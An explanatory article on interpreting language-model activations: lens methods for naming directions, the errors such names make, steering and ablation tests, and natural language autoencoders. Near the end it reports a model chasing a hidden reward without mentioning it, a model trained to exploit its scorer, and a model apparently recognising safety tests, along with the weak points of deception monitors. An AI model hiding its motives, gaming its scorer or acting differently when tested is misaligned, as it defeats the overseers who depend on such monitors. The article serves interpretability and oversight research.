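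To test the second step, Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are single tokens and split each in two, for example *airport* into *air* and *port*. They built a vector from the pieces and ranked the J-lens vectors of all 500 words by their cosine with it, in effect listing its nearest neighbours among the model's own directions. The right word came first in 98.0–99.8% of cases, depending on the model. When they instead averaged the vectors of the two pieces, it came first in at most 66.8%.

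To test the full method, they wrote 2,400 prompts that each imply an unstated phrase. One describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model should represent *black hole* internally before producing *event horizon*. They tested five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and counted a success if the unstated phrase ranked in the top ten at any of the middle layers.

| Method | Target among the candidates | Target in top ten (average) | Target in top ten when supplied as a candidate |
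|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 30.1–56.4% | 36.6% | 80.2–98.8% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 43.0–75.5% | 54.5% | 81.8–95.9% |
| Template lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 67.5–80.8% |

Most failures happen because the method never proposes the right phrase. The template lens does badly largely because its list contains only a quarter of the targets, even after Gong and colleagues tripled the list's length. When they supplied the target, the template lens scored 80.8% on the largest model, close to the J-lens version's 83.3%.

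The first step uses the prompt as well as the activation, so it can propose a phrase that fits the text but plays no part in the model's computation. The second step is meant to filter out such phrases. To test it, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and substituted the activation from a paired prompt. The ranking moved towards the other prompt's phrase. They also swapped one phrase's vector for another's in the model. With the J-lens or R-lens versions of the vectors, the new answer entered the top ten and the old one dropped out in 15.7–59.4% of trials, depending on the model. With random directions of the same size, this happened in at most 1.6% of trials.

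Longer names can describe things that no single token could. Gong and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B two versions of a puzzle about ages, one consistent and one with contradictory statements. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both, but the readout favoured *youngest person* for the consistent version and *contradiction between the statements* for the other. For puzzles like this, there is no independent record of what the activations represent, and for the 2,400 prompts there is only a partial one. If a prompt implies *black hole* but the phrase is missing from the list, the lens may have missed it or the model may never have represented it.

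## Errors in names taken from nearby words, and tests that expose them

A lens can omit the right phrase from its list or rank a plausible but wrong one first. The table lists five ways a name taken from nearby words can be wrong, with a warning sign and a test for each.

| Error | Sign in the list | Test | Known from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite polarity | Words from both ends of a scale, such as *safe* and *dangerous* | Run the model on texts about each end | Word vectors |
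| Topic taken for content | Words from one subject that couldn't replace each other | Compare texts with the same subject but different content | Language models |
| Near member of the category | Several members with close scores, such as *39* and *41* | Change the member and see whether the top word follows | Language models |
| Frequent or hub token | Punctuation, or a word that also tops unrelated lists | Count each token's appearances across unrelated activations | Language models, mostly small ones |
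| Surface form taken for meaning | Variants of one spelling, or words from one language | Reword, translate or transliterate the text | Language models |

Researchers have found four of these errors in language models, though not always in lists from a lens. Reversed polarity is well established for word vectors, but its occurrence in directions is still inferred from the word-vector evidence.

### An invented case: honesty or deception

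Suppose a direction's nearest words are *honest*, *truth*, *lie* and *deceive*. They fit the labels "honesty" and "deception", as well as a broader label that covers both, such as "truthfulness". Reading further down the list probably won't show which label is right, so we need to test the labels on texts.

We collect 25 texts in which someone tells the truth, 25 in which someone deceives, 25 general discussions of truthfulness and 25 texts on unrelated subjects. We run the model on each text and count the direction as active if its score passes a threshold we fixed beforehand. It is active on 4 of the honest texts, 21 of the deceptive ones, 6 of the discussions and 1 of the unrelated texts, or 32 in total.

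Each label predicts which texts will activate the direction. Recall here is the share of the predicted texts that activate it, and precision is the share of the 32 active texts that the label predicted.

| Label | Texts it predicts | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | honest | 4/25 = 16% | 4/32 = 13% | 0.14 |
| Deception | deceptive | 21/25 = 84% | 21/32 = 66% | 0.74 |
| Truthfulness | honest, deceptive and discussions | 31/75 = 41% | 31/32 = 97% | 0.58 |

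"Deception" is clearly the best of the three labels, even though *honest* and *truth* are at the top of the list. "Truthfulness" has the highest precision only because it covers three quarters of the texts. A label broad enough to cover every text would have 100% precision, so precision is of little use without recall.

The 84% recall is based on only 25 deceptive texts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 94%. Precision depends on the mix of texts. Among 1,000 texts, with 10 of each truth-related kind and 970 unrelated ones, the same rates would give about 51 active texts, only about 8 of them deceptive. Precision would then be 16%, so a monitor built on this direction would mostly raise false alarms.

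The 100 texts also can't separate "deception" from "falsehood", because the deceptive texts presumably contain false statements too. To separate them, we would need honest mistakes, where the speaker believes the false statement, and misleading statements that are literally true. It helps to write down the closest rival label before collecting texts, because the texts can only rule out a rival if we would expect different results under the two labels.

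The choice of contrast matters just as much in automatic tests. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a feature's label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. The label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. In our example, "honesty" would probably pass, because the direction is active on 16% of honest texts and 4% of unrelated ones. Adding deceptive sentences to the neutral set would expose the mistake.

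A test in *SAGE* (2025) is harder to pass by accident. A language model again writes sentences from the label alone, but a sentence counts only if it activates the feature to more than half the highest activation in the feature's ten strongest examples. If new honest sentences behaved like our 25, "honesty" would score around 16% or less. In a second test, a language model uses the label to predict, from 0 to 10, how strongly each token of unseen text will activate the feature. This text includes examples with low, medium and high activation.

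Lens lists can also mislead about the model's attitude to a concept. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude models copied a sentence while instructed to think about a concept or to ignore it. Without either instruction, the concept almost never topped the J-lens readout. When the models were told to ignore it, it reached the top in some trials, though in far fewer than when they were told to think about it. So *deceive* could appear in a readout because the prompt told the model not to deceive anyone.

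### Why a cosine is a poor grade for a label

Testing labels on texts is slow. A faster method is to compute the cosine between the embeddings of the proposed label and the right answer, but this gives antonyms high scores, for the same reason that *cold* is a neighbour of *hot*.

Suppose the first number in a label's vector measures how much the label concerns truth-telling, and the second measures whether it leans towards deceit (positive) or honesty (negative). Let "deception" be (3, 1), "honesty" be (3, −1) and "sales tricks" be (1, 2). If the right answer is "deception", the cosine is 8/10 = 0.80 for "honesty" and 5/√50 = 0.71 for "sales tricks", so the label with the opposite meaning scores higher than the one that is only too narrow. Someone relying on "honesty" would read every warning as reassurance, whereas someone relying on "sales tricks" would still recognise some of the deception.

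Real embeddings have many more numbers, but the antonym tests described earlier give little reason to expect better from them.

Researchers use cosines between labels for somewhat different purposes. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares 95,206 pairs of sparse autoencoder features and finds that features with closer directions have more similar descriptions on average. This is reasonable evidence that nearby directions concern related subjects. But the average would probably rise in much the same way even if many descriptions had the right subject and the wrong polarity.

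*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the cosine to catch labels that are too alike. It takes the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and counts how many have descriptions in the top 10% for similarity. A high count is supposed to mean that the labels blur real differences. But features for honesty and deception could easily point in very different directions, and their similar but correct labels would then count as a fault.

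Cosine similarity is better used to sort labels into groups by subject. A person or a language model can then compare the labels within each group, check explicitly whether any are opposites, and use the texts to choose among those that remain.

### Right subject, wrong content

Mathematics is a good place to look for labels that capture only a topic, because definitions determine which concepts include which others. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, built vectors for 201 mathematical concepts, such as groups, rings and trees. Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept, and Gangloff derived the vectors from the activations at the end of those texts.

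Gangloff then drew a graph with an arrow from one structure to another whenever every example of the first is also an example of the second. Every abelian group is a group, for instance, so an arrow runs from abelian groups to groups, but not back. The distance between two structures is the number of steps between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. This distance is the "symmetric part" in the title because it is the same from either end.

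The concept vectors reflected distance well. Texts about one structure scored higher on the vectors of structures close to it in the graph, and the scores fell steadily with distance. The vectors gave hardly any sign of which structure includes which:

| Comparison | Concept vectors | Word statistics | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A structure scores higher on one that includes it than on an unrelated one at the same distance | 49–55% | 50% | 50% |
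| The score is higher from the narrower structure to the broader one than in reverse | 54–59% | 47% | 50% |

The ranges cover four models and three layers, and every confidence interval included chance. The word statistics came from the same texts, without any language model's activations. They are counts of words and pairs of consecutive words, weighted toward distinctive ones and compressed much as in older word-vector methods. After Gangloff removed what these counts could explain, the concept vectors no longer reflected distance either.

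A group is abelian if the order in which you combine its elements doesn't matter. The integers under addition are abelian, since 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, but S₃, the group of rearrangements of three objects, is not. Yet texts about S₃ scored significantly higher on the "abelian group" vector than texts about the integers. Presumably texts about S₃ use more of the vocabulary of group theory, while texts about the integers are often about ordinary arithmetic.

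The models had the missing information. Gangloff tested a probe trained to tell true statements of the form "x is a c" from false ones, using structures that did not appear in its training statements. The hardest cases were near misses, such as the false statement that S₃ is an abelian group. The probe scored a true statement above a near miss about 85% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter model and 98% in a 32-billion-parameter one.

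Gangloff also built new vectors from questions such as "Is x a c?", taking the activation at the end of the object's name and subtracting the average for objects that don't belong to c. On these questions, the new vectors ranked members of a structure above non-members 82–89% of the time, while the original concept vectors were at or below chance. Neither kind of vector got more than two of six right on the strictest comparisons in ordinary texts, where the two objects differed only in the property at issue.

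Gangloff's vectors come from averaging texts, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a lens gives a bad label. It does provide a useful baseline for testing labels, which is to count words in the same texts. If the counts predict a direction's activity as well as the label does, there is no evidence that the label describes anything beyond vocabulary. Testing an honesty label this way requires deceptive texts that never mention lying and honest texts that mention it often.

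### Forty, 39 and 41

When a list contains several members of a category, the category is usually a safer label than the first member listed. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, the J-lens readout began with *lines*, *sentence* and *length*, and in the middle layers it included *forty*. It also contained *39*, *41*, *43*, *fifty* and *thirty*.

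We recognise *forty* as correct because we can count the line. If we had the direction without a text, we could fairly label it "about forty" but not "exactly 41", yet a small change in the scores could rank *41* first.

The stray numbers have at least two possible explanations. Number words occur in similar contexts and may have similar output vectors, so the lens could be giving an imprecise reading of a count that the model represents exactly. Or the model's own count may be approximate. To test this, you could prepare lines of 35 to 45 characters, record the lens's top number for each, and separately ask the model for the count. If the model's answers are exact but the lens's numbers are not, the error comes mainly from the lens.

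In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage set in the past and asked it either to predict the next word or to say when the events took place. *Past* appeared in the readout only when the model was asked when the events took place. When it predicted the next word, it still chose one that fitted the tense, so it was using the property even though *past* was not in the readout. The absence of *deceive* from a list is therefore weak evidence that deception plays no part.

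### Common tokens and the two forum studies

A token that tops the list for many unrelated activations is little help in interpreting any one of them. An unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 ran into this problem. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in the J-lens matrix, the J-lens seemed to overtake the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens had come top across 60 prompts, and all of them were filler such as commas and spaces. Lenses were scored by the rank they gave the model's next token, so a lens could do well by always favouring common tokens.

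You can find such tokens by applying the lens to activations from 1,000 unrelated texts and counting how often each token reaches the top ten. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token appears 1,000 × 10 / 100,000 = 0.1 times on average. A token that appears 50 times is a hub, so its presence in any one list means little. The same check finds hubs in word2vec, and a few such words were removed from the template lens by hand for the same reason.

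The GPT-2 study counts against using the J-lens on small models, but it has little bearing on names in large ones. The study, a forum post, covered two models, the larger with 355 million parameters, and built the lens from at most 150 text sequences instead of 1,000. It mainly tested whether a lens recovers the model's own next token, and didn't test unspoken intermediate words, where the J-lens has its strongest results. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. But the experimenter checked the code carefully and tried several settings, so a simple programming error probably doesn't explain the results.

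The forum review of the J-lens supports the opposite conclusion. The reviewer and two junior researchers reproduced several of the main results on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, using only 25 prompts to build the lens. This is better evidence for large models, though Anthropic had invited the review and its new findings were preliminary. The reviewer thought the lens was more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and wanted more data on false positives. Neither study measured how often the names from a lens are wrong.

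### The same meaning in another script

A label such as "political leaders" describes a meaning, so the feature it names should respond to political leaders in any language the model handles well. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A simple rule converts one script into the other, so the two versions of a sentence have the same words and meaning.

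Karne ran Gemma 3 27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with rewordings checked by native speakers. The features came from sparse autoencoders, and their labels came from Neuronpedia, where a language model writes each label from the texts that most activate the feature. Karne kept features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and whose labels described content. The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

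| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian 30.1% of the time on average, about four times as often as reworded English. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Serbian, because Karne selected the features for being active on English and Russian. The comparison between scripts doesn't have this problem, and at the same layer the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, even though only the letters had changed.

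Karne suggests that the features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most in training, since Serbian is rare on the web and Cyrillic Serbian is even rarer. This fits the order of the rows, but the study didn't vary the training data. Karne also counted a feature as active only if it was active at the last token of the sentence, and when a feature was inactive, a more general one may have been active in its place. So a miss doesn't mean that the model failed to understand the sentence.

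These labels came from activating texts, so the problem isn't limited to labels taken from nearest words. A lens list can give some hint of a direction's range, as when *water*, *água* and *eau* appear together, but the direction may still be inactive in a fourth language. If a label will support a monitor, the test texts should include the languages, scripts and styles that the monitor will be used on.

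### Nearby words against activating texts

A direction's label usually comes from either the words it promotes or the texts that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these two sources on about 12,000 features and neurons from four models. To get descriptions based on promoted words, they applied the logit lens to each feature and gave the highest and lowest 50 tokens to GPT-4o mini, which wrote a description. For activating texts, they used descriptions that language models had already written from those texts.

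Descriptions from activating texts were generally better at predicting what activates a feature, while descriptions from nearby words were generally better at predicting what happens when the feature is amplified. The differences were often large, up to 15–30 percentage points. Combining both sources gave the best results overall. Nearby words are also easier to find, because this takes one matrix multiplication instead of a search through a huge collection of text.

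The researchers also read both descriptions for 100 features from Gemma 2:

| How the two descriptions relate | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| They cover different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The nearby words give a more general concept | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One feature was active on sentences about competition in finance and business, while the words it promoted were about war. Either description alone would be misleading, but together they suggest the right one, metaphorical war, as in *trade war* and *bidding war*. The 41% may not hold for features in general, because the researchers looked only at descriptions that had passed tests of both input and output. That makes the 13% more striking, since even descriptions that pass both tests can have nothing obvious in common.

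A label can also get polarity wrong by confusing the tokens a feature promotes with those it suppresses, which is a separate problem from antonyms having similar vectors. The model that wrote descriptions for Gur-Arieh and colleagues received both kinds of token, and they didn't distinguish between the two when they assessed the result. A feature that suppresses *lie* could therefore get a description about lying. Keeping the two lists separate, and stating in the label which one it came from, avoids this.

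Nearby words can also help find texts that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as "dead", meaning that no known text activated them, and built prompts from their nearby tokens and descriptions. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those in its feed-forward layers. In 73% of the successes, a single token after the start marker was enough, while sentences written from the description worked in 12%. The comparison favours tokens, because the researchers tried 1,450 token sequences per feature and only 150 sentences. A feature activated by a single token may also be responding to the token itself rather than to the concept in its description.

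### Steering and ablation

Texts can establish when a direction is active, but not what it does. For that, researchers change the activation and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to the activation h:

h → h + αv

Ablation removes the part of h that lies along v:

h → h − (h · v / |v|²) v

With h = (3, 1) and v = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 1) and ablation gives (0, 1). The swap experiments described earlier combine steering and ablation.

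The three labels for the honesty case make different predictions:

| Label | Steering towards the direction | Ablating it while the model deceives |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | More misleading statements | Fewer misleading statements |
| Honesty | Fewer misleading statements | No improvement, or more of them |
| Truthfulness | More talk about truth and lies | Less talk about truth and lies |

A steering test should measure whether the model's statements are misleading, because steering may only make the word *lie* more frequent. Steering with a random direction of the same size is a necessary control, since any large enough change can damage a model's writing.

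In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' version, the model continues three open-ended prompts such as "I think" at four steering strengths, which gives 12 short texts. They repeat this with two randomly chosen features. A language model then reads the label and tries to pick the set that matches it. Random guessing would be right one time in three. The researchers describe the results as fairly noisy.

Like their test with neutral sentences, this procedure can miss a label that names the opposite of what the feature represents. If steering produced a set of deceptive texts and the two random features produced texts about football and cookery, a judge given the label "honesty" would probably still pick the deceptive set. Adding texts steered in the opposite direction (with a negative α) to the choices would make the judge decide between honesty and deception.

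Gangloff's experiments are a reason not to reject a label just because steering fails. Adding a mathematical concept vector worked only within a narrow range of strengths, beyond which the text became incoherent. Within that range, it often shifted the model's internal score for the concept without changing the text in a way that a judge could detect. Inserting one sentence that never named the concept shifted the score less, but changed the text in a way the judge noticed.

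This happens because the direction that best detects a concept differs from the one that makes the model write its name (the writing direction). The cosine between the two averaged 0.06 to 0.09 for emotions, and its median was 0.01 to 0.02 for mathematical concepts. Steering with the detecting direction at strength α pushes along the writing direction by α times the cosine, so at a cosine of 0.02 it takes 50 times the strength needed when steering with the writing direction itself. A concept vector can therefore detect its concept fairly well but be nearly useless for steering.

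A failed ablation is also ambiguous, because the model may encode the same content along other directions. A successful one is more informative, especially if adding and subtracting the direction have opposite effects and a random direction has neither effect.

Gurnee and colleagues also told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. While the model processed this message, they added the J-lens vector of a word such as *lightning*. The model output the right word in most trials, and only at the point in the reply where the answer belonged, so the vector wasn't just forcing the word out throughout the reply. This is decent evidence for the name of a direction that the model can report on, but a direction can affect behaviour without the model being able to report it.

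### Descriptions that can rebuild the activation

Most of the errors above come from squeezing a direction into a few separate words. A sentence can include a negation, or say who is deceiving whom. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method in May 2026 that writes such sentences. They work mostly at Anthropic, and the method uses two copies of the language model under study:

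1. The verbalizer receives a single activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector of the same size as the activation.

Training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the original. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

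Here h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because without this step the verbalizer produced nonsense. This training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

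This objective doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

A description can have the wrong polarity and still get a good FVE. Suppose an activation differs from the average by (3, 1), where the 3 represents the subject of truth-telling and the 1 represents deception as opposed to honesty. A description with the right subject but with honesty in place of deception would give (3, −1). The squared error would be 2² = 4 and the total is 3² + 1² = 10, so the score for this activation would be 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. A description that mentioned only the subject would give (3, 0) and score 0.9. Training therefore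 discourages a reversed description, but only in proportion to how much of the activation the reversal affects.

One experiment tested polarity directly. The prompt offered Claude Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, and then the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activation did. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and steered the model with the difference between the two. It then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random direction had less effect. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it can't have worked just by promoting the words of the answer. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

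Another edit changed *rabbit* to *mouse* in a description of the model's plan for a rhyme. Steering the model with the difference between the two versions worked about half the time, and some of the resulting verses were odd.

The most serious weakness is that the descriptions contain false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text never mentioned. For a rhyme about a rabbit, it quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and most of the false claims were still related to the text. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

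Two checks help a little to distinguish true claims from false ones. True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to settle individual cases. Both checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Claims about what the model is thinking can't be verified that way, and the verbalizer, a capable language model, may infer things the activation doesn't contain.

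In that situation, a researcher can change something that should make the claim more or less true. Many descriptions suggested that Claude recognised a safety test as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, and in every evaluation such descriptions became less common or stayed equally common. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test also moved the rate in the expected direction. The rates are useful only for comparisons. Finding such a description in 20% of transcripts doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

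The descriptions can also help uncover a model's hidden aim. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden aim of exploiting supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI investigator with access to the descriptions found this aim without seeing the data that had instilled it, but in only 12–15% of attempts. With other tools for inspecting the model's insides, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from a later layer didn't mention the scoring system.

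The method needs too much compute to be used widely. Training it for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and describing each activation then takes hundreds of tokens. A lens needs only a single matrix multiplication, so it makes sense to scan a long text with a lens and generate descriptions only for the few places that look interesting.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic wants such tools soon because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer of their mistakes. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but as of December 2026 its interpretability team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
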